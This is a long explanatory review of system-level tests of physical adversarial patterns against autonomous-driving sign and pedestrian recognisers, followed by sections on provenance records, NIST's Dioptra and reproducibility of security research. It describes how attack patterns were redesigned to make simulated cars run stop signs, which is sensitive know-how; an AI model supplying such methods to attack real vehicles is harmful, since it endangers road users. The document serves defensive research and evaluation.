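Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined real images with simulated driving. They printed full-size stop signs with three published white-box attack patterns (RP2, SIB and FTE). They filmed each sign from a driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and counted how often the recogniser detected it. In the SVL simulator, they deleted detections at random to match these rates. The rest of the driving software had to track the sign, plan a stop and brake.

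The table gives the average share of images in which the recogniser missed the sign, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line at 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack | Recogniser | Sign missed | Stop line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

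The highest figure in the "sign missed" column is misleading, as the results for each distance show.

| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

YOLO v2, an old recogniser, could not detect any stop sign more than 20 metres away. An unaltered sign would therefore have scored 66% by the same measure, only five percentage points less than the attacked sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, the recogniser detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. A component-level success rate means little unless researchers also report how often the component fails without an attack.

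The car's software also includes a *tracker*, which registers an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after a long run of misses. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of images taken 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

One of the trackers that Wang and colleagues tested drops an object after 40 consecutive misses. If an attack hides the sign in each image independently with 90% probability, its chance of hiding the sign in a given run of 40 images is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. With a 98% success rate per image, the chance is still only 45%. For a tracker that drops an object after six consecutive misses, the 90% attack has a 53% chance of hiding the sign in a given run of six.

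On a real drive, however, two images taken a twentieth of a second apart look almost the same, so a recogniser that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. Because Wang and colleagues deleted detections at random within each distance range, their simulation probably had fewer long runs of misses than a real drive would. The attacks may therefore be stronger at the system level than they appeared in the simulation.

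### Redesigning the attack around the car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car. Their version, SysAdv, makes two changes to how the attacker trains the pattern.

The original attacks gave equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the image. A sign of height L at distance D appears with size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. A car moving at constant speed takes as long to go from 40 metres to 20 as it does to cover the last 20 metres, but the sign only doubles in size during the first stretch, so small sizes are much more common. The number of images at each size is proportional to 1/s², and SysAdv weights the sizes in that proportion.

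The other change in SysAdv limits training to a middle range of distances. Hiding the sign achieves nothing once the car is too close to stop, and beyond a certain distance the recogniser cannot detect the sign anyway.

The redesigned signs made the simulated car cross the line in about 70% of runs on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the recogniser and speed. The average excludes cases where the car failed to stop even for an unaltered sign. The improvement is strong evidence that the earlier rates of zero were due as much to the design of the attacks as to the resilience of the car.

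The zero violation rates also depended on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues tried the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three trackers and two braking strengths. It caused violations in 18% of runs on average and in 50% with one combination. All of these violations happened with the gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), which takes about 36 metres to stop a car from 35 mph, compared with about 20 metres at 6 m/s². FTE hid the sign in almost every image taken from more than 30 metres away but in few taken from 15 to 25 metres, so a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign at distances where the attack works.

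Other targets may be less protected than stop signs. Collisions occurred in about 47% of simulated runs when the pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a published pattern intended to hide the wearer from the recogniser, and in 82% when the pattern was redesigned. Wang and colleagues do not give the collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

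### Four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same researchers, tested four car models on sale in the United States. They borrowed or rented the cars, which were from 2023 and 2024. They list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson) but, to protect the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one, which they call C2, recognised both.

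These were black-box tests. The team created each pattern using a recogniser it could download, then tested whether the pattern also fooled the car. Three attacks, two source recognisers and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have. This measures the output of the car's recognition system, not whether the car brakes.

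Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two, RP2 and SIB on C2's stop sign recognition, succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred attacks between academic recognisers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted images and Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

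Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about each combination. By the calculation used earlier for runs without a crash, three failures out of three are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate the significance of a single combination because its results do not vary, but this calculation does not need variation.

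### Memory of earlier detections

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory, so they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, so they had stored it far longer than a normal tracker would. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorization* because the car deletes the sign from memory when it passes the location, however long that takes.

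Memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the car needs t seconds to memorise a sign, and its approach lasts for m such periods. If an attack succeeds in each period with probability x, independently of the others, then

- it hides a real sign from start to finish with probability xᵐ;
- it makes the car memorise a fake sign at least once with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%. To use success rates measured at different distances, Wang and colleagues divide the visible distance d into n ranges with rates f₁ to fₙ. At speed v, each range lasts for d/(nvt) periods, so the chance of hiding the sign is

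(f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

They recalculated the success of earlier hiding attacks with this formula, averaged over several speeds and values of t.

| Attack | Share of images | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to other recognisers | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The formula can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Measured per image, SIB was better at hiding stop signs than at faking them. With memory included, the formula predicts that SIB's transferred attacks hide a sign 12% of the time and fake one 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the reversal is unconfirmed, but it is a good reason to test them next.

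The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change. They depend heavily on t, and the experiment showed only that one second is long enough. For the white-box RP2 attack at 25 mph, the formula gives about 10% if t is one second and 1% if it is half a second. The formula also treats the periods as independent, although a pattern that works at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to work at 15.

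Memory does not fully explain the road results either. Both successful attacks were on C2, which has memory, while the one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it. The other attacks may have failed because the downloaded recognisers were too different from those in the cars. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, which seems right.

The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. If the sign is visible for 30 metres and an attack hides it in each one-second period with probability 0.9, the chance that it stays hidden for the whole approach is 75% at 25 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. In the PASS demonstration, however, the slowest speed helped the attacker, because the car took more images close to the sign and the tracker eventually dropped the sign. The effect of speed therefore depends on how the car stores its detections, which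 can't be measured by testing the recogniser alone.

### Newer driving models

Recent research has moved towards *end-to-end* models, in which a neural network turns camera images directly into a driving plan. *AD²* (2026) compares how well such models drive in closed loop with and without an attack. This is the right comparison for them because they may not produce a list of detected signs, without which missed signs can't be counted. The nearest component-level measure is how far the planned path differs from a human driver's path in recorded data, but this is a poor guide to harm, as is a forecaster's average error.

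*AD²* uses the term "system level" for some open-loop tests, which run a complete driving system on recorded data, whereas Shen and colleagues reserve it for closed-loop tests.

*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes another closed-loop platform. MetaDrive, a simple simulator, moves the traffic, and a generative model turns each scene into a realistic camera image, which the driving model uses to choose its path. The platform first records a drive, then repeats it with another vehicle on a physically plausible path chosen to cause trouble, so the adversary is another driver rather than someone who alters images.

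The same design could help test printed patterns, because MetaDrive's runs repeat much more reliably than CARLA's. But a generative model might blur or redraw a small pattern, so a team would first have to check that a generated image of an attacked sign fools the recogniser as often as a photograph of the sign does.

### How to read the gap

Component tests overstate the danger of attacks that hide stop signs from a car's detector. They count misses at distances where the car cannot see the sign or no longer needs to, and they leave out the driving system's trackers and memory. High success rates on images are therefore poor evidence that an attack would make a car run a stop sign.

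But the system-level tests may understate what a determined attacker could do. They used patterns designed to fool the recogniser. The redesigned patterns did much better in simulation, but Wang and colleagues did not try them on commercial cars. RP2 and SIB never made the simulated car cross the line, yet each hid a stop sign from C2 in all three runs. RP2's inventors had reported that under 20% of its transferred attacks succeeded, so in this case the component result understated the danger. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in normal driving.

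The four cars are also a small sample. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure combines the sales of all five candidate brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. A brand may use different cameras and software in different models, so 33.2% is closer to an upper limit. But an attack that works on only one model can still be a serious problem, because a manufacturer may sell the same system in hundreds of thousands of cars.

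### What tests on closed products cannot provide

Researchers testing a commercial car can observe only its display and its behaviour. When an attack fails, they cannot tell whether the recogniser identified the object despite the pattern, the tracker compensated for missed detections, or the car used a stored earlier detection. Wang and colleagues could not determine why C2 was vulnerable, or why its stop sign recognition failed when its speed limit recognition did not. Without access to the software, they also could not test a defence by changing one component.

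Manufacturers can also change a car's software with an update. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer, which may since have fixed it. If the attack fails for a later team, they will not know whether the original result was wrong or the car has changed. Hiding the models' names makes this problem worse, although it was part of the agreement with the companies. A team can at least record the software version and, at the start and end of each session, test both an unaltered sign and an attack known to work.

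It is also hard to repeat a road test many times. Someone has to change the signs and drive the car again for every run, so three runs of up to 14 signs took over two hours per car. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison. They could spread the runs over several afternoons and use their light meter to match the conditions, but they would need the cars for much longer.

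Running open driving software in a real vehicle would avoid the first two problems. The PASS project has a computer-controlled Lincoln sedan and car-sized chassis, and it supports open-source driving systems. A team could record every detection and track as such a vehicle approaches a real sign, then repeat the run with the same software a year later. The team would not get direct evidence about products on sale, but it could measure one attack on the recogniser, in simulation and on the road with the same pattern and software.

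## Recording how a result was made

A team can repeat a road test a year later with the same software only if someone recorded exactly which software the first test used. Grid simulations need similar records, because a forecaster's error under attack depends on a weather file, a simulator, two trained networks and a dozen or more settings. A provenance record lists these and shows how each led to the next, so that a researcher can find the sources of a number, or every number that a faulty source affected.

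### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a general model for recording how a result was made, called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the model's three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a trained network or a physical sensor. An *activity*, such as a simulation run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

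Relations connect the three types. In W3C's notation, part of the record of an attack on a forecaster could look like this:

```
used(attack, forecaster, -)
used(attack, detector, -)
wasGeneratedBy(alteredReadings, attack, -)
wasAssociatedWith(attack, ben, publishedMethod)
```

The hyphens stand for omitted times. The last line records that Ben was responsible for the attack and names the *plan* he meant to follow. A plan is an entity too, separate from the code Ben ran, so the record can hold both. A reader could then spot a mismatch like the one between the step rule that Zhou and colleagues printed and the one they probably used.

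An entity's fixed aspects matter because things change. Moreau and Missier point out that a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge. Likewise, a level sensor before and after recalibration should be two entities, and a corrected weather file should get its own entry instead of overwriting the old one.

### Hashes and signatures

A file name is a poor identifier because someone can change the file's contents without changing its name. A *content hash* is a short code that a program computes from the file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing one byte gives a completely different hash. The download page for NIST's *Dioptra*, a software platform for testing learned models, lists a SHA-256 hash beginning with d86c497e for the 15-megabyte source file. Anyone who downloads the file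 can recompute the hash and compare the two.

Among a trillion different files, the chance that any two share a SHA-256 hash is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴, so accidental matches are not a practical concern. The page also lists an MD5 hash, but an attacker can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so a security testbed should not rely on it.

For a dataset with thousands of files, a team can hash each file, write the names and hashes into a list, and hash the list. A single hash then identifies the whole dataset, and if it differs later, the list shows which files changed. A hash depends on a file's bytes, so saving the same meter readings in another format changes the hash.

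A forger who changes a file can also replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature makes this harder. The team computes the signature from the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the forger changes the file, the old signature no longer matches, and the forger cannot make a new one without the private key. The team therefore has to keep the private key away from any machine that runs attack code.

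A signed entry can still go missing from a log. To make the loss detectable, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. A forger who changed entry 40 of 100 would have to recompute that entry and the 60 after it, and the final hash would no longer match the copy that an outside partner holds.

Signatures are useful against some poisoning attacks. If a utility signs its meter data on arrival, it can detect later changes to the stored data. But if the meters were already under-reporting, the utility will sign the false readings, and checking the signature will not expose them.

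### A record for the load-forecaster attack

The table sets out a record for an experiment like the Vanderbilt attack. Each row is an activity.

| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the grid | Grid model version, weather file hash, simulator build, run settings | Meter readings |
| Prepare the data | Meter readings, weather file, preparation code, time ranges, scaling | Training set and test set, each with a hash |
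| Train the forecaster | Training set, training code version, seed, container image | Forecaster weights and their hash |
| Train the detector | Training set, training code version, its own seed, container image | Detector weights and thresholds, with their hashes |
| Attack | Test set, forecaster, detector, attack code and settings | Altered test set |
| Evaluate | Both test sets, forecaster, detector, evaluation code | Forecast errors, with their units |

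The weather file appears twice because the simulated customers respond to temperature and the forecaster reads temperatures directly. The attack settings would include the share of meters the attacker controls, the limit on each change, the number of steps, the rule for each step, and whether the code clips the result. The record should also state who ran each activity and on what date.

Most of these entries are short. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a thousand of them take up only 32 kilobytes. The files themselves take up far more space, but the team has to keep them too, because nobody can recover a lost dataset from its hash.

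### When the weather file proves wrong

If the team learns that its weather file for one summer, W1, came from the wrong station, a program can find the affected results. It starts a list with W1, adds everything that an activity generated after using something on the list, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. Applied to the table, this adds the meter readings, both datasets, both networks, the altered test set and the final errors. The grid model, the simulator and the attack code are unaffected.

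The search is most useful when a team has reused its files. Imagine three results:

- R1 comes from a forecaster trained and tested on data made with W1.
- R2 uses the same forecaster but tests it on data made with another weather file, W2.
- R3 uses W2 for both training and testing.

R1 and R2 are in doubt, but R3 is not. Anyone who checked only the weather files used for the test data would have missed the problem with R2.

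The search finds results that an error might have affected, and these can include some that it did not affect. Moreau and Missier warn that an activity can use one thing and produce another without deriving the second from the first. Their example is an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a simulator might load a weather file for the whole year but simulate only July, so an error in the December temperatures would not affect the result.

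The team can check this without redoing everything. It corrects the file, reruns the simulation and the data preparation, and compares the hashes of the new training and test sets with the old hashes. If they match, the later results are still valid. This works only if both steps are deterministic. Otherwise, the hashes will differ even when the correction made no difference.

### When two runs disagree

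The other common question is why two runs of what should be the same experiment produced different results. A program can trace both results back to their sources and compare the hashes of items that played the same role. In the invented example below, the second run reused the first run's detector and retrained only the forecaster.

| Item | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model, weather file and simulator | 41c8 | 41c8 |
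| Training and test sets | b07e | b07e |
| Training code and seed | 5d13 | 5d13 |
| Container image used for training | 7be2 | e02a |
| Forecaster | 9a16 | c44f |
| Detector | 2f90 | 2f90 |
| Attack code and settings | 88d1 | 88d1 |
| Altered test set | 60ab | 1e75 |
| Mean squared error under attack | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Both runs used the same attack, but the altered test sets differ because the attacker computes the changes from the forecaster, and each run has a different forecaster. The forecasters' data, code and seed match, so the earliest recorded difference is the container image. If the images had matched too, different forecasters would mean that the training was not deterministic or that the record lacked an input, such as the graphics driver version.

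The container image is only a possible cause until the team has retrained several times in each container. If the containers give consistently different errors, the team can compare their packages. If 12 packages changed and only one is responsible, the team can find it in at most four rounds by swapping half of the remaining candidates each round. Each round also requires several training runs.

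### What a code repository leaves out

Git, which many teams already use for their code, works well for text files but becomes unwieldy with large ones, because ordinary copies of a repository include its history. A single uncompressed camera stream of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 20 images a second produces about 450 gigabytes an hour. Trained weights cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since each retraining changes nearly every number in the file.

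A container solves part of the problem, but building it again from the same recipe can produce different contents. The example in NIST's *Create a Custom Worker Container*, a guide to extending Dioptra, lists two Python packages without version numbers, so someone who builds the container next year may get newer versions of both. A team should record the hash of the finished image and keep a copy of the image.

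Even the finished image leaves out the graphics driver and the processor, which belong to the host computer. Two builds of a plant simulator from the same source code can round differently if the teams used different compilers or compiler settings, so the record needs the hash of the executable file as well as the source version.

Physical equipment is harder still to record because a hash can't identify it the way it identifies a file. Suppose a sensor sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, which a controller converts to a water level between 0 and 1,000 millimetres. At 12 milliamps, the level is 500 millimetres. If a technician changes the upper end of the scale to 1,020 millimetres, the same current gives 510, and a later team could mistake the extra 10 millimetres for the effect of an attack. The record should therefore include each device's serial number, firmware version, scale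 settings and last calibration. A person usually has to enter some of these by hand, so those entries are the most likely to be missing or out of date.

### What the tools capture

Few teams will keep such a record by hand for long, so the choice of tool depends mainly on what it captures automatically. MLflow, an open-source program for tracking experiments, stores the parameters, metrics and files that the training code logs, and can log some of them automatically for common machine learning libraries. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it also packages projects and manages models. MLflow is weaker when the data changes. *From Data to Decision* (2025) reports that MLflow and similar platforms generally assume a fixed data layout and have limited means of tracing where individual data came from.

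DVC (Data Version Control) keeps large files outside Git and stores their hashes in small text files inside Git, so that a version of the code points to a version of the data. Users can also declare a pipeline in which each stage lists the files it reads and writes. DVC reruns a stage only if something on its list has changed, so it can miss changes to a file that the stage reads but doesn't list.

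*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) says that both tools can track data versions, model versions and training settings, but are unsuited to recording preprocessing steps or the choice of input features. This seems to understate what DVC can do, since preprocessing can be a stage in its pipeline. The criticism is fairer when applied to the reasons for a choice, because DVC can show that a script removed 20 sensors from the data, but someone still has to write down why.

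Testbeds also need to record which simulation produced the data a model was trained on. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, treats links between inputs, simulations, models and outputs as something scientific work needs in addition to MLflow's records. It describes Workflow Run RO-Crate, a format that packages a run's history with its inputs, outputs and code and already works with several workflow systems. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) describes another option, MLflow2PROV, which extracts provenance from version control and experiment tracking systems into one database that users can query.

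A team starting from scratch could use *yProv4ML* (2025), a Python library with logging commands similar to MLflow's that saves its records in a PROV format. According to its paper, keeping records could also let researchers look up earlier experiments and reuse training settings instead of searching for them again.

| Tool | What it records | What a testbed team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Parameters, metrics, files and models that the code logs | Changing datasets and their link to the simulation |
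| DVC | Hashes of declared files, and the stages that connect them | Undeclared inputs, drivers and hardware |
| yProv4ML | Logged files, parameters and metrics, in a PROV format | Anything that happened outside the logged program |
| Dioptra | Versions of its own workflows, code modules and outputs, and the history of runs | Simulator build, drivers and hardware |

A team can combine these tools, and Dioptra already includes an MLflow server. But combining them takes work, and every manual transfer between tools can leave a gap in the record of how a result was made, as could happen between the grid simulator and DeepForge.

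### Dioptra

NIST's cybersecurity centre built Dioptra to compare attacks and defences under many conditions. NIST's *Motivation* explains that combinations of attacks, defences, models and datasets multiply quickly. Five attacks, six defences, four models and three datasets give 360 experiments, which is too many to track by hand. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*) that open-source development began in 2022 and that the platform left its alpha stage on 26 July 2024. The new features included provenance tracking for all elements of an experiment. The latest release on the Python package index in May 2026 was version 1.1.0.

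Researchers extend Dioptra with *plugins*, collections of Python files whose functions perform tasks such as training a model or altering its inputs. NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines an *entrypoint* as a workflow of these tasks with adjustable parameters, and a *job* as one run of an entrypoint. Dioptra checks that each value passed to a task has the right type. A job can save an output, such as a trained forecaster, as an *artifact* for later jobs to load.

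When a job starts, it goes into a queue. A *worker*, a container with the necessary software, picks it up and runs the tasks. NIST's *Architecture Overview* describes a central store that holds the datasets, models, other artifacts and results.

Dioptra automatically takes a *snapshot*, a fixed version of a resource at one point in time, so editing a plugin does not erase the version that an earlier job used. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* shows that a researcher can retrieve a job's old snapshots by number. A later job that loads a forecaster also reads it from a snapshot, which preserves the link between training and attack. Together, these features provide most of the machine learning information that the two queries need. NIST's examples of resources with snapshots include experiments, plugins, entrypoints and artifacts but not workers, so a team would be wise to save the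 hash of the worker's image separately.

Access control is much less finished. Dioptra has user accounts, but NIST's *Groups* says that there is currently one public group, in which every user has full permissions. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, a catalogue entry from July 2024, said that access controls were coming "soon", and the page for version 1.1.0 still says so. If a red team and a blue team share one installation, each can presumably read and edit the other's work. A utility that lends its grid model for a test should insist on a separate installation.

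NIST's *Worker Container Requirements Reference* specifies that each Dioptra worker needs a username and password for Dioptra and the keys to its artifact storage. Attack code running in a worker may be able to read these credentials and, if the keys permit it, alter the evidence from its own experiment. Teams that run untrusted attack code should limit the permissions of that worker's keys and keep a copy of the experiment record elsewhere.

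### Whether Dioptra can run a plant

NIST's introductory examples for Dioptra include tests of vision and audio models, according to *Workflow Architecture*, and the platform's documentation does not seem to describe a plant simulator. Adding one looks feasible because a worker can include operating system packages, scripts and other files. A team could install GridLAB-D in a worker and write a plugin that starts the simulator. The worker would still have to run Dioptra's own process and connect to Dioptra's network.

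A closed loop is harder to handle because tasks in a Dioptra workflow cannot send output back to earlier tasks. The forecaster and the grid have to exchange values repeatedly, so both would have to run inside one task. Dioptra would store that task's inputs and outputs, but not what happened in between unless the team's code saved it.

PROV records have a similar limitation, since an entity cannot be its own ancestor. A meter reading at noon and the reading an hour later have to be separate entities, with the forecast and the operator's decision between them. This quickly becomes impractical, because a 90-day simulation that exchanges values every second has about 7.8 million exchanges. It makes more sense to treat the whole closed-loop run as one activity, save the exchanges in a log, and record the log's hash. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes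 a similar arrangement, in which the software behind yProv4ML keeps detailed metrics in separate files so that the main record stays small.

Dioptra could also save some of the plant's behaviour as *metrics*, which are numbers linked to the steps of a job. NIST's example is the accuracy after each round of training, but a plugin could report the megawatts shed in each simulated hour. The team would then have a system-level result alongside the forecaster's error, with the same record of how it was produced.

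Several simulators, or a real controller, could run outside the worker and communicate with it over a network. Dioptra would then record the plugin that contacted them, but not the simulator build or firmware version. The team would have to collect those details at the start of each run and save them as an artifact.

### A complete record of a wrong result

A provenance record shows where a result came from, but it doesn't show that the result is correct. If a team lets test data leak into training, its score will be misleading even if the record is complete and accurate, and another team can follow that record to reproduce the same misleading score.

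Restoring all the software does not guarantee the same numbers either, because even an exact copy can round differently on another graphics processor. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* says that rerunning an experiment directly from a shared provenance file is "not yet achievable" with yProv4ML, although its developers are working towards this.

Such differences usually stay small, but the attack on the load forecaster can magnify them because it uses only the sign of the gradient. If the gradient for one meter is +0.0000001 on one machine and −0.0000001 on another, the attack raises that reading on the first machine and lowers it on the second. The detector can also magnify small differences, because a reading just below its threshold on one machine may be just above it on another. A team should therefore store the altered readings along with the attack code,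 so that others can check the evaluation on exactly the same readings and rerun the attack as a separate test.

Hashes are suitable for checking inputs, but results need to be compared within a tolerance. Forecast errors of 0.7801 and 0.7802 have unrelated hashes, although almost any reader would count the second as confirming the first.

### Records that are too revealing to publish

The full record of a security experiment may contain a working attack, a utility's grid model and the network addresses of its controllers. Other researchers would find the result much harder to check without this record, but publishing all of it would also help anyone who wanted to attack the utility.

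As a compromise, a team can publish hashes of its files and show the files only to reviewers or partners who agree to protect them. The hashes commit the team to those files, so it cannot later swap in a more convenient dataset. This works well for large files, but a hash does not hide a short or predictable value. If a team hashes the whole-number percentage of meters that the attacker controls, an outsider can hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. A household reading between 0 and 20 kilowatts, rounded to a tenth of a kilowatt, has only 201 possible values. To prevent such guessing, the team can append a long random number to each value before hashing it and share that number only with the reviewers, along with the data.

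The history of a result can also be sensitive, even when the files are not. If a public record lists a controller's firmware version, an attacker may learn which known flaws to try. The team could publish the complete machine learning record and describe the plant only by its general type, as long as an independent reviewer has access to the omitted details.

### Whether records make reproduction easier

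The case for provenance records rests mostly on reasoning. No study seems to have compared how many researchers in two similar groups could reproduce a result from the same materials when only one group also had a PROV-style record. The closest measurement comes from *ReproBridge* (2026), which studied how coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) reproduce machine learning experiments from the material the original researchers released.

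*ReproBridge* compared the raw releases with improved versions that had cleaned-up code, a procedure for setting up the environment, scripts that launched each experiment, and a guide that explained any corrections. Across four agents, the improved versions raised the success rate by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points and cut the agents' running costs by 16.8% to 23.7%.

This is good evidence that instructions for rerunning an experiment save effort, at least for coding agents, but weaker evidence for provenance records, which describe what happened and may not explain how to do it again. A newcomer could not work out which script to run first from a list of correct hashes. In PROV's terms, *ReproBridge* tested something closer to plans than to histories, so a testbed should probably store a tested launch script with every record.

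Preparing the material also takes effort, since the improved versions preserve what someone learned by reproducing the experiment. If preparation takes as much effort as one reproduction from the raw release, the reported savings would make up for it after five or six later reproductions. A popular benchmark would easily be reproduced that often. Most testbed experiments might not be, although the original team would also save effort whenever it reran its own work.

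Other studies suggest that tools cannot make up for missing information. *A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility* (2025) compared eight reproducibility tools and assembled 18 experiments that at least one of them could reproduce. The researchers had to complete lists of dependencies and add missing steps. The collection is useful for comparing tools, but it does not show how often they succeed because it leaves out experiments that none of them could reproduce.

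Files also disappear. *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments* (2025) tried to reuse the experiments that other researchers had used to demonstrate similar tools, but found only two articles whose experiments were still available and complete. Since even experiments chosen to demonstrate reproducibility tools can be lost, a testbed team should deposit its files in an archive that will outlast the project's server.

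The value of the two queries would be easier to measure than the effect on reproduction. A team could put an error into one weather file, then ask one group of colleagues to list the affected results using the provenance record and another group to do so using only the project's folders and notes. The team would then compare how long each group took and how many affected results it missed.

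## Reproduction attempts, surveys and shared facilities

A detailed record of an experiment helps outsiders only if they can obtain its code and data and get the code running. The best figures on how often this works come from computer security as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about cyber-physical testbeds.

### How often outsiders can rerun a security paper

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They searched for each paper's code and tried to run what they found, spending up to an hour getting each program to work and up to ten hours training models. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one.

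The study found code for 298 of the 744 papers (40%). The code ran for 44% of those 298 papers but gave the published result for only 59 (20%), or about 8% of the 744.

Most attempts failed before there was a result to compare, so the other 92% were not necessarily wrong. The counts for the four conferences, which total slightly more than 298 programs, include 166 that did not run, 66 that ran but lacked inputs, settings or useful output, and only 11 that gave a different result. About 70 programs therefore produced something comparable, and 84% of those agreed with the paper. The study has no result for the remaining 674 papers.

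A successful rerun doesn't prove that a paper is right either. Olszewski and colleagues point out that mistakes in the code carry over into the rerun, as leaked test data would. A failed replication is also weak evidence that the original result was false. Even with 30 attacked and 30 clean driving runs, about one careful team in five would miss a real rise in the collision rate from 30% to 70%.

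Many of the missing pieces would have been easy to supply. Only 17% of the programs came with a trained model, and only 22% fixed the split between training and test data. One program was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". Outsiders could not get the data for 269 papers, and 243 of those papers gave no reason. A utility may have good reasons to keep its meter readings private, but readers can't judge those reasons if the paper leaves them out.

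An hour is not long to spend on unfamiliar software, so a patient specialist would probably succeed more often. However, the team chose machine learning partly because it needs less special equipment than fields such as wireless security, so experiments with industrial controllers are probably harder to rerun.

### Newer figures and the value of badges

Many of the same researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which covered all security topics at four other conferences from 2013 to 2023.

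| | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 744, all using machine learning | 2,009, on all security topics |
| Papers with code or data | 40% | 29% |
| Share of these that ran | 44% | 35% |
| Share of all papers reproduced | 8% | 3.9% |

The last row is not a fair comparison. The 3.9% covers only material that ran and was designed to repeat the paper's experiments, so it excludes working tools that researchers released for other purposes. The later study also accepted results within 10% of the published ones instead of 5%.

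The trend is more encouraging than the averages. In the later study, the share of papers that came with code or data rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share whose code ran rose from under 1% to 21%. Some of the second increase may be due to the age of the programs rather than better habits, because the oldest had had a decade to stop working.

Some conferences have artefact evaluation committees, whose members try to run the code of accepted papers and award badges such as ACM's. The 2023 study found no statistically significant change (p = 0.068) in how many papers shared code after 2020, when the first of its four conferences set up a committee. But the test pooled all four conferences, and the other three had no committee during the period, so pooling could easily have diluted a real improvement at the first.

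The 2025 study compared two conferences that had run committees since 2017. At ACSAC, programs that went through the committee were more likely to run than other programs, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so the committee may have made no difference. The conferences may differ because ACSAC's evaluators work with the researchers for a month and let them fix problems, whereas WiSec's try the code and report the outcome. Researchers with better code may also be more willing to submit it.

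Code that earned a badge may no longer run years later. Olszewski and colleagues could run about two-thirds of the programs that had the badge for reproduced results. Most of the rest lacked data or needed equipment such as particular phones or radios. One program in the study, which may or may not have had a badge, turned off a standard memory protection on the user's computer and left it off, without any mention of this in its instructions. Outsiders should therefore isolate other people's research code as carefully as they would their own attacks.

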